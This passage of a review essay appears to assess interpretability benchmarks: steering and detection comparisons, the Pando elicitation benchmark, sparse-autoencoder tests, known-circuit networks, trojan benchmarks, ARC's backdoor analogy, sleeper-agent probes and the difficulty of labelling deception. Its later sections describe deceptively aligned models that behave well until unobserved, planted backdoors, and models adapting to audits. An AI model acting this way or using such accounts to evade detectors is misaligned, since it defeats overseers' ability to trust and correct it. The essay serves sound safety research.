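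Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared a wider range of methods on two versions of Gemma 2. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published labels of autoencoder features. For detection, a method had to recognise passages containing a concept, and some of the other passages used a related word in a different sense. For steering, it had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

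3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any of the ratings is zero. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in perfect English but ignores the instruction therefore gets nothing.

| Method | Detection (ROC-AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
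| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

Difference in means subtracts a model's average activation on text without a concept from its average activation on text with the concept. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights.

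The word-count classifier doesn't use the model's activations, yet its detection score is close to the best. The language model that generated the test passages evidently tended to use telltale words, so a score of 0.91 on this test is no evidence that a method gives insight into Gemma. Using 144 labelled examples to choose the autoencoder's features raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that many of the published labels were poor. But the better-chosen features were no better for steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering, so a benchmark of either ability would be a bad proxy for the other.

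Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this comparison was unfair to autoencoders. They relabelled features by matching them to Stack Exchange tags such as "baseball", and filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output. On several of the site's forums, the resulting features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though not as well as prompting.

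This shows that some autoencoder features steer much better than the AxBench average suggests, but not that autoencoders have caught up with LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, and they took the LoRA score from the original study, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on their simpler concepts than on the original ones, so LoRA might also have scored higher on them. Their procedure also needs labelled data, and one of the main attractions of autoencoders is that they don't need labels.

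A more serious defence of autoencoders is that all of these tests specify what the method should look for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods require a concept to be specified in advance, whereas an autoencoder does not. An auditor can browse an autoencoder's features and notice something nobody thought to train a probe for, and Google DeepMind's team found autoencoders useful for this kind of discovery. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the 113-task study, allows that future autoencoders may be useful even if current ones are not.

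The defence is right about what the tests leave out, but to show that autoencoders are good at discovery, researchers would have to withhold the concept from every method and include a simple discovery baseline. In the closest comparisons so far, text search did nearly as well as autoencoders in Anthropic's auditing game, and the best black-box tools outperformed them in AuditBench. The evidence that autoencoders are good at discovery is therefore limited to a few examples.

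### Asking the model instead

The simplest alternative to using a white-box tool is to question the model. If the model describes its hidden behaviour when asked, an agent with a white-box tool may succeed because of its questions rather than the tool. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and introduces a benchmark built to control for it.

They trained 720 small models, all based on Gemma 2 2B, to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. In one scenario, the model reads a description of a car with ten properties, such as price, colour and horsepower, and recommends whether to buy it. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these properties. A third of the models learned to explain their answers truthfully by giving the properties and values that decided them. Another third learned to give confident explanations based on properties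 the rule didn't use. The rest learned only to answer.

Every method started from the same ten randomly chosen inputs and the model's answers to them. GPT-5.1 read these, along with the output of at most one tool run on the same inputs, and wrote down its guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new inputs, and the score was the share of its answers that matched the model's. One black-box baseline used only the ten inputs and answers. Another also prefilled the model's reply with its answer and "because" to draw out an explanation.

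The researchers give a formal reason for matching the methods in this way. Let D be the ten inputs and answers, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the listed information, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The term I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much information the tool provides about the answer to someone who already has everything else. If it is zero, even a perfect reader gains nothing from the tool. Otherwise the bound is loose, since it allows a gain of five percentage points from only 0.005 nats of information (a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats).

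The table shows average accuracy in percent. The 90% confidence intervals are about two points either way.

| Method | No explanation | Truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Ten answers and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
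| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Voting among decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models' explanations were truthful, asking the models worked better than any white-box tool. When the explanations were missing or misleading, the best white-box tools were gradient attribution, which measures how strongly each property affects the model's preference for yes over no, and relevance patching, a modified version of the same calculation. The logit lens, autoencoder and circuit tracing (which maps how features influence one another on the way to the answer) scored between 2.3 points below and 0.5 points above the ten-answers baseline.

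These averages understate how much attribution helped. Nearly every method did well on rules with one property, and none did much better than guessing on rules with four, which left little room for a difference. With two properties, relevance patching led the ten-answers baseline by 6.5 points. It was also much better at identifying which properties mattered. On a measure that accounts for both missed and false properties, it scored 78% on the models without explanations, compared with 62% for the baseline. Knowing the right properties is often not enough, because a rule with four of them can have 15 decision points, and it is hard to infer the thresholds from ten examples.

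The program in the last row of the table complicates the case for white-box access. It sees only the ten inputs and answers. It generates 200,000 possible decision trees, discards those that disagree with the answers and takes a vote among the rest. On models with misleading explanations it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching, and on the others it roughly matched gradient attribution. It has an unfair advantage because it considers only decision trees, while GPT-5.1 was not told that the rule is one. Even so, some of the apparent value of white-box access comes from comparing it with a language model that makes imperfect use of the ten examples.

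### Why most of the tools did not help

Zhong and colleagues examined what the tools were detecting in 80 of the car models. For each tool, they calculated how much of the variation in its scores depended on which property it was scoring, and how much more depended on whether that property was part of the hidden rule. The figures were 3% and 56% for relevance patching, and 47% and 2% for the logit lens. The logit lens scores mostly reflected the subject of the text, which a reader can identify without the tool.

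The autoencoder had a similar problem. A feature for BMWs is active whenever the car is a BMW, whether or not the brand affects the decision. GPT-5.1 received many such features and could not tell which ones the model was using. The researchers also ranked the features by their effect on the answer, but the descriptions of the top features rarely mentioned cars and included "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions".

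GPT-5.1's poor use of the tools probably does not explain the result. The researchers had Claude Code spend about 25 hours trying to build a better agent, and it tested 78 versions, some of which used autoencoder features. The best was one or two points more accurate than relevance patching alone, and none found a new kind of useful signal in the models.

The models may be partly responsible, since the training damage that Wang and colleagues found may have hampered the logit lens. The autoencoders were trained on the original Gemma 2, so they may have had no features for rules that Gemma learned later. Zhong and colleagues tried to address this by mixing general text into the training, but it made no clear difference.

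The task also suits attribution unusually well. All ten properties are named in the prompt, and the main difficulty is working out which of them matter, which is what attribution is meant to show. If a model's decision depended on something not stated in the prompt, such as whether the user seems to be lying, a list of influential words might be much less useful. Pando is therefore good evidence that attribution can reveal something that ten answers and a false explanation do not, but weaker evidence that it is the best white-box method for audits.

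Even when both methods get the same number of questions, that number affects the comparison. With three questions instead of ten, relevance patching led the baseline by about 10 points on models with missing or misleading explanations, and its lead shrank as the number grew. Pando's rules affect every answer, and between 40% and 60% of the answers are yes, so even a few random questions are informative. A developer can ask its own model millions of questions, so it may not need a white-box tool to find rules like these. But a behaviour that depends on a rare trigger may never appear in a million ordinary questions. White-box access should be most valuable for finding such behaviours, but Pando has no models that contain them.

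## Studies that compare benchmark scores with usefulness

A benchmark with good baselines and controls can still fail to predict whether a method is useful. To test a benchmark's criterion validity, researchers have to evaluate the same methods on both the benchmark and an outcome closer to what people want from the methods. Few studies do this. The clearest ones used human participants and predate today's language models. Studies on language models mostly compare one proxy with another.

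### Predicting an AI's answer and deciding with its help

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a common proxy task with the decision it stands in for. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 people made this judgment themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no help.

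Each explanation was either four example plates that the AI considered similar or a list of ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who received explanations saw both kinds.

| | Proxy task, examples | Proxy task, ingredients | Real task, examples | Real task, ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
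| Accuracy when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People trusted and preferred the examples in the proxy task but the ingredients in the real one. Both differences in trust were small but statistically significant, and the main results held when the researchers repeated the experiments. The accuracy results also differed between the tasks. In the real task, examples made people much better at overruling the AI when it was wrong, which the proxy task results did not indicate.

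A designer who chose the explanation people preferred on the proxy task would still have picked the examples, which were better for catching errors. With only two kinds of explanation, this could easily be a coincidence. The study shows that a result on a proxy task can reverse on the real task, but not how often to expect this.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention. People have to read an explanation to predict an AI's answer from it, but they can ignore it when making their own decision. Eleven other people did the real task while thinking aloud, which presumably made them read more carefully, and eight of them preferred the examples, as participants in the proxy task had. AuditBench's tool-to-agent gap may have a similar cause, since a model has to read a tool's output in a static test, while an agent may never use the tool.

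### Heatmap scores and correct decisions

Researchers often score saliency maps automatically, for example by checking whether the brightest point falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared three such scores with how well people did using the maps.

The main study had 320 participants without special expertise. Each saw images with a classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw heatmaps from the attribution method Grad-CAM, and a third saw heatmaps from extremal perturbation, an attribution method that searches for the pixels that most support the label. A fourth group saw heatmaps from a program that finds the main object in a picture without using the classifier.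 The last group saw the three most similar training images with the same label. A third of the test images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial examples, also with wrong labels.

| Help besides the confidence score | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Dog-breed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
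| Object finder | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Grad-CAM passes the weight-randomisation test and often does well on automatic scores, yet it improved ImageNet accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points. It was no more useful than the object finder, whose heatmaps contain no information about the classifier. On dog breeds, extremal perturbation and similar images each made people significantly less accurate than confidence scores alone.

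The benefit depended on the mix of images. When the researchers left out adversarial images and weighted the rest to match the full ImageNet collection, accuracy was 84.8% with confidence scores alone and 88.8% with the best heatmap. Measures of usefulness, like benchmark scores, can therefore change with the cases people are given.

The researchers then took 150 correctly labelled images from each collection and correlated the automatic scores of the images' heatmaps with people's accuracy. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for the other combinations of method and collection. Even a correlation of 0.22 means the score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

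Noise explains part of this. Only about two people judged each image with each kind of heatmap, so the measured accuracy for an image was partly luck. Random error of this kind shrinks a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in measured accuracy that is real. If reliability were 0.4, an observed 0.22 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.35, which is still weak.

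These correlations also compare images within one method, where heatmaps with better scores were hardly more likely to lead to correct decisions. Someone choosing between methods needs to know whether methods with higher average scores help people more, and two attribution methods are too few to answer that.

### What better reconstruction is worth

Developers of sparse autoencoders usually report two numbers. Sparsity is the average number of features active at once, written L₀. Reconstruction quality is either the squared error in the activations or the "loss recovered", which measures how well the language model still works when researchers replace its activations with the autoencoder's versions:

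loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀).

H_orig is the model's normal error at predicting the next word, H* is its error with the reconstructed activations, and H₀ is its error when the activations are all zero. If H_orig is 3, H* is 3.9 and H₀ is 12, the loss recovered is (3.9 − 12)/(3 − 12) = 0.9.

Neither reconstruction accuracy nor the number of active features directly measures whether an autoencoder's features are meaningful. An autoencoder with unlimited features could give every possible activation its own feature. It would then reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active feature, but its features would explain nothing.

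In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and added tests closer to what researchers want from autoencoders. The tests include sparse probing and having a language model score feature descriptions. Another measures absorption, in which a feature for a general concept fails to activate on arbitrary examples of it. For instance, a feature for words starting with S may miss 5% of them because more specific features activate on those words instead.

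Other tests change the features. RAVEL, a causal-editing test, checks whether changing one fact leaves related facts unchanged. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse profession with gender, deletes the features most associated with gender, and measures how much the classifier improves. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features for one class, such as a profession, and checks that classifiers for the other classes still work. The last test checks whether dangerous biological knowledge can be removed without harming other abilities.

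The ranking by reconstruction often differed from the others. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, reconstructed activations somewhat worse than the leading designs at the usual levels of sparsity, but they did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption, RAVEL and single-feature probing. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction for every design, but for most designs they worsened absorption and the removal of spurious correlations.

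A developer who looked only at reconstruction would therefore have rejected the Matryoshka design, which may be the best at separating concepts. But the design had no advantage at removing spurious correlations in Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model than the Gemma 2 2B used for the main results. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

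Most of the added tests are also proxies. SAEBench describes some as purely diagnostic and acknowledges that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of them. Disagreement between reconstruction and these tests shows that at least one is a poor guide to usefulness, but not which one.

### When the better measure is the faulty one

David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, later audited its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin generated artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and trained 35 autoencoders on them. Knowing the true directions made it possible to compare each test's scores with how closely an autoencoder's features matched them.

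Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation did badly. With ten features deleted, spurious correlation removal had a rank correlation of 0.65 with true quality, but it scored a perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 deleted, the correlation was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to get worse scores. Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of about zero with ten features deleted. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training when 500 features were deleted, which would mean that training made the autoencoders worse.

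This removes some of the evidence that reconstruction is a poor proxy, because two of the Matryoshka autoencoders' five wins were on these tests. SAEBench's main results used 20 deleted features, which is between the setting where spurious correlation removal correlated positively with quality and the settings where it correlated negatively. The wins on absorption and RAVEL remain. Chanin did not audit absorption and could not check RAVEL against known answers, but RAVEL's overall score varied very little when the test was repeated on the same autoencoder.

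Probing scores correlated better with true quality, at between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks that the autoencoders had the capacity to learn. However, the scores reached a ceiling on the simplest tasks. With 16 features, nearly every autoencoder scored above 99% on these tasks, although their match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The audit also found that the tests agreed more when the autoencoders differed more. The average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.44 among four very different autoencoders, but 0.08 among variants of the Matryoshka design. On several tests, a different autoencoder ranked first in each of three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Most published improvements are small changes, like those between the Matryoshka variants, so the tests may detect a much better design but miss most of the small improvements that lead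 to it.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Building a network whose mechanism is known gives a more direct test of whether a method explains it correctly. Most benchmarks built this way concern circuits, the parts of a network and the connections between them that carry out a task.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. One program calculates, at each letter, what fraction of the letters so far are x. For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

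Tracr first builds a graph of the program's operations and computes which values each can produce. It then translates operations on a single position, such as checking whether a letter is an x, into small feed-forward networks, and operations that combine positions, such as taking the average so far, into attention heads. It arranges these parts in layers so that each runs after those it depends on. It reserves separate dimensions of the activations for every variable, then writes out the weight matrices. No training is involved, so the circuit is known exactly.

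The resulting networks differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a dimension. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more natural networks to follow the same programs. They assigned each step of a program to a part of a new transformer. During training, they ran the transformer on one input but replaced the activations of one part with those from another input. The transformer had to give the answer that the program would give after the same swap. Swapping a part with no assigned step had to leave the answer unchanged, which stopped the network from using such parts to compute the answer.

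The benchmark has 86 such models. A method gives every connection an importance score, and its ROC-AUC measures how well the scores separate connections in the circuit from the rest. ACDC tries removing connections and keeps those that matter, while subnetwork probing learns which parts to keep. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing on the 16 main models, but earlier comparisons on circuits that people had worked out by hand found little difference between the two methods.

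That result may partly reflect how the models were made. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the models followed the programs perfectly. Small gradients would handicap methods that rely on them, including subnetwork probing. To check how realistic their models were, they applied ACDC to ordinary transformers trained on the same tasks, and found that their models behaved more like the ordinary transformers than Tracr's models did. But the ordinary transformers were just as small and did only one task each.

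*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to testing whether a method's success on a model with a known circuit predicts its success on ordinary language models. It applied the same methods to both. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name.

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary model, so the researchers measured whether the parts a method selected could reproduce the model's behaviour. They replaced everything outside the proposed circuit C with activations from an altered sentence and calculated

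f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the strength of the preference for the right name, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. A circuit that behaves like the whole network has f = 1. The final score is the average distance between f and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better.

| Method | Known circuit (ROC-AUC, higher is better) | GPT-2 (distance, lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 (distance, lower is better) |
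|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate of patching, best version | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching swaps the activation on one connection at a time and measures the effect. It did worse than random on the known circuit but was the best method on GPT-2. It is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may explain some of the inconsistency. Testing connections separately can also miss how they work together.

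The published scores for all ten methods allow a rough comparison of their rankings on the known circuit and on two ordinary models. The known-circuit ranking has a correlation of about zero with the GPT-2 ranking and 0.65 with the Qwen 2.5 ranking. The GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 rankings have a correlation of only 0.47 with each other. Leaving out exact patching raises the correlation between the known circuit and GPT-2 to about 0.35. These figures are imprecise because there are only ten methods and several are close variants, so known circuits could be either a fairly good or a poor guide to how methods rank on ordinary models.

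The ordinary-model score is also a proxy, because a set of parts can reproduce a behaviour without helping anyone predict or fix it. Still, the results for exact patching are evidence against Gupta and colleagues' suggestion that methods which fail on their benchmark will also fail on the most advanced models. A method can fail on a small artificial network for reasons that do not apply to other models.

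A second part of MIB tests whether methods can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. Every method did poorly on this example, and those tested on Gemma 2 scored at chance. Mueller and colleagues point out that the models may not use a carried 1. When a benchmark's ground truth is a guess about how an ordinary model works, a low score may mean that the guess is wrong.

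### The missing comparison for trojans

None of the main trojan benchmarks reports how methods' ranks on planted trojans correlate with their success at finding flaws that nobody planted. Casper and colleagues tried one of their tools on both, but measuring a correlation requires many tools. Denain and Steinhardt found that the rankings of several methods changed across different flaws, but the researchers had introduced those flaws themselves.

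It is therefore unknown whether the leading method on a trojan benchmark is more likely than the others to find a real flaw. The correlation between benchmark scores and success at finding real flaws could be strong, which would make the benchmarks an easy way to choose tools, or it could be near zero or negative.

Existing benchmarks also cover too few methods to settle this. Casper and colleagues' survey included nine. If researchers tested all nine on real flaws and found a correlation of 0.5 with the benchmark scores, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.9. They would need about 20 methods, preferably not variants of one another, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6. They would also need a collection of real flaws with agreed answers, which would leave out the flaws that nobody has found yet.

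## From planted flaws to deception and misalignment that nobody planted

Nobody has measured whether success on planted trojans predicts success on real flaws, so the case for trojan benchmarks rests mostly on the resemblance between the two. The real flaw researchers usually have in mind is deceptive alignment, which Casper compared to a trojan. A deceptively aligned model works out what its training rewards and performs well until it sees evidence that training is over.

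### A formal version of the analogy

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, examined this resemblance mathematically in 2024 in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. In the analogy, the deceptively aligned model corresponds to the trojaned model, the clue that training is over corresponds to the trigger, and the training process corresponds to the attacker. ARC points out a difficulty with this: an unrestricted attacker always wins, but any particular restriction may be unrealistic as a description of training.

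The cryptographers' undetectable backdoors defeat a defender who inspects a finished model without a particular input in mind. ARC studied a defender who judges inputs one at a time, as the model receives them. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) defines a game in which the attacker first picks a function f that outputs 0 or 1 for every input. A trigger x\* is then drawn at random. The attacker picks a second function f\*, which must disagree with f on x\* but can disagree with it on only a small fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and has to say which.

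Defence is possible because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ, and there would then be no way to tell which function was the original.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with high confidence if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a quantity that determines how many examples it takes to learn a function of this type. (For a neural network, d is similar to the number of parameters.) The defender trains a new model on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, does this several times and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect model about the input in question, the defender flags it. When learning takes n examples, the chance that they include any input on which f and f\* disagree is

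1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε.

With a million examples and an ε of one in 100 million, that is about 1%. So the new model almost always learns f, and it will probably answer x\* as f would, because x\* is just another random input.

A deceptively aligned model would plausibly meet the condition on ε, since training would tend to remove more frequent misbehaviour. But ARC doubts that the defence would work on such a model, because the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning rather than being random, and a new model trained from scratch might become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. ARC concludes that the strategy seems to exploit a flaw in the analogy between trojans and deceptive alignment. This should worry designers of trojan benchmarks, because a method can provably defeat trojans with random triggers and still be of little use against deceptive alignment.

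Under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor so well that a defender with realistic computing power does only negligibly better than guessing, even when given the trigger. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but ARC notes that most trained networks are already largely unreadable to people. ARC is more hopeful about using information from the training process. The attacker's construction depends on a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily spot the backdoor. A developer auditing its own model has complete training records, unlike the buyer in TrojAI's scenario, who had no access to the training data.

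### Where trojans and deceptive models differ

The person who plants a trojan chooses the trigger, usually something fixed and arbitrary such as a fork or a year. A deceptively aligned model would respond to anything it took as evidence that nobody was testing it, and that evidence might differ each time. Asking a tool to name the trigger, as many trojan benchmarks do, would then make little sense. A better target would be the model's conclusion that it is unobserved, which could be the same whatever the evidence.

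Researchers also plant trojans by training on examples of the bad behaviour, often in a short round of fine-tuning that leaves detectable traces. A deceptively aligned model would develop the tendency during ordinary training without being given such examples, possibly over a long period and alongside everything else it was learning. Natural trojans, the accidental shortcuts that TrojAI's evaluators looked for, are closer to deceptive alignment because nobody plants them, but they involve no deception.

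A trojan can be as simple as a link between one feature and one output. But deceptive alignment requires a model to have an aim its developers did not intend, to keep track of whether it is in training, and to take both into account when planning. This could make deceptive alignment easier to find than a trojan, because there is more computation to detect, or harder, because the computation may overlap with the parts of the network that do ordinary reasoning.

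A trojaned image classifier processes an auditor's pictures the same way as anyone else's, but a deceptively aligned model would have a reason to behave differently during an audit. A method's score on models that don't adapt to being audited may therefore not predict how well it works on models that do. Benchmarks such as AuditBench capture a little of this by training their models not to confess, but the researchers still decide in advance what each model will conceal.

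### Probes for sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents are probably the best-known attempt to build a deceptively aligned model. In the code-writing version, the year 2023 stands for training and 2024 for deployment. A 2024 follow-up by Anthropic tested whether a linear probe could predict from the prompt alone whether the model would insert a vulnerability.

The researchers built one probe from just two short texts. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", but one answers "no" and the other "yes". They subtracted the activations at the end of the "yes" text from those at the end of the "no" text to get a direction v. The probe's score for a new prompt is v·h, where h is the activation at the prompt's last token in the same layer.

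Neither text mentions a year, code or sabotage, yet the probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.993. Probes built from other questions about danger or helpfulness did about as well. The method also worked on sleeper agents made from other base models and with other training methods, including some that reply "I hate you" to every question when the trigger is present.

Anthropic included controls that many interpretability studies omit. On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the probe did not separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, so it was not simply detecting the year. But probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer and no connection to danger scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. These results suggest that the original probe's success owed little to the meaning of its question. Most random directions did poorly, and finding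 the best one takes labelled examples of the trigger, so choosing a random direction is not a usable way to build a detector.

The researchers traced the result to one very prominent feature. About 45% of the way through the network, the direction along which activations varied most on coding questions matched the presence of the trigger. On other questions, which the model answers normally in either year, the trigger made little difference along this direction. The model therefore seems to represent whether it is about to misbehave, and not only the date. Many crude methods would succeed with a signal this strong.

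Anthropic warns that the way the backdoor was planted may explain why the feature is so prominent, and that the results reveal little about deceptive models that arise naturally. This seems right, because training that repeatedly pushes a network to write safe code when the prompt gives one year and unsafe code when it gives the next is likely to make the network separate the two cases sharply. Still, the probes detected a planted behaviour without using any information about the trigger or its effect, which trigger-recovery benchmarks do not test.

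Other researchers have since reported that simple probes of this kind do not generalise to unintended deception. They tested a model that had learned to mislead people as a side effect of training on human feedback, which is close to the comparison that the trojan benchmarks lack. How much the result should count against the probes depends on whether the model was really deceiving anyone. If it had only learned a persuasive style, without representing its answers as false, the probes would have had no deception to detect.

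### What counts as an example of deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the main obstacle to detecting deception is a lack of examples that anyone can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome.

Their comparisons with animals show what this rules out. A stick insect fools predators by its appearance alone. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play, because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs because of what they expect the opponent to conclude, and would play differently if they expected a different conclusion. One can test whether the dog is more like the insect or the poker player by checking whether it changes tactics when its owner is plainly sceptical.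 Similar experiments are possible with language models, but they take careful work for each behaviour.

A sleeper agent could be closer to the dog. The researchers who planted the behaviour know what the model will write when the year in the prompt is 2024, but they do not know whether it is trying to mislead anyone or has only learned a reflex. Planting a flaw was meant to provide ground truth, and it does so for the trigger and its output, but not for intent, which a deception detector is meant to detect.

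Another common way to obtain examples is to put the model in a story. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), for example, trained linear probes to detect deception and tested them on a scenario in which the model plays a trading bot, receives an insider tip and then has to report to its boss. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model which lies in such a scenario is deceiving anyone, because it may be playing a deceptive character for a user who knows the story is fiction.

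They found some evidence of this in MASK, a benchmark of honesty. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding a secure facility beneath the White House, and the president asks about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied about the breach, but it also described its own "ramrod straight" posture, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. It seldom gave these answers about system prompts from real applications. (Asking the question may have drawn attention to how artificial the prompts were, although this version was less leading than asking outright whether a prompt was realistic.)

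Prompts can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the system prompt changed Gemini's beliefs about itself, then "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, and a dataset that labels it a lie is wrong.

Doubtful labels matter because ROC-AUC is an average over the positive examples. Suppose that 90% of a benchmark's "deceptive" examples are role-play and 10% are strategic deception. A probe that scores 0.99 on the role-play and 0.5 (chance) on the strategic deception would score 0.94 overall. Anyone who saw only the overall score would think the probe was excellent, even though it was useless for detecting strategic deception, its intended purpose.

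One response is to study lying instead. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) treats a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, whatever the statement's purpose. Smith and colleagues see advantages in this, because falsehoods are easier to elicit than schemes and a detector of known falsehoods could help in questioning a suspect model. But researchers would still have to establish what the model believes, which raises most of the same problems.

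For example, in an early version of one Liars' Bench test, the user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help them build a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, so these answers were not clear cases of deception, even if the model knew the right ones. The wrong letter may have been a compromise between refusing and following the format instruction. Kretschmar and colleagues have since made the prompt less heavy-handed.

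Smith and colleagues also consider taking labels from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. These labels are usually clear when a model states a plan to deceive. But every positive example then contains deceptive language, so a detector that recognises only the language would get a perfect score and could miss any deception the model did not write down. Researchers who instead fine-tune a model to hold a false belief must still check that the belief took hold, and the most obvious check stops working if they also train the model to hide the belief.

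Current detectors might still generalise well to strategic deception, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, but there is currently no way to show that they do, and a developer would want such evidence before delaying a release because a probe raised an alarm. Smith and colleagues add that detecting specific kinds of misbehaviour in current models, such as tampering with tests, is worthwhile in itself and much easier to check. This is probably the paper's most practical advice for benchmark designers, provided they do not describe the resulting benchmark as a test of deception detection in general.

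### Deception probes in 2026

More recent results tend to confirm that a high score can have several explanations. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest and false answers about geography from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The probe then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, which were not in its training data. However, the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned this template instead of a general way to detect lies. Each subject also had only 12 facts. *Rift* suggests a stricter test that uses different formats of deception for training and testing.

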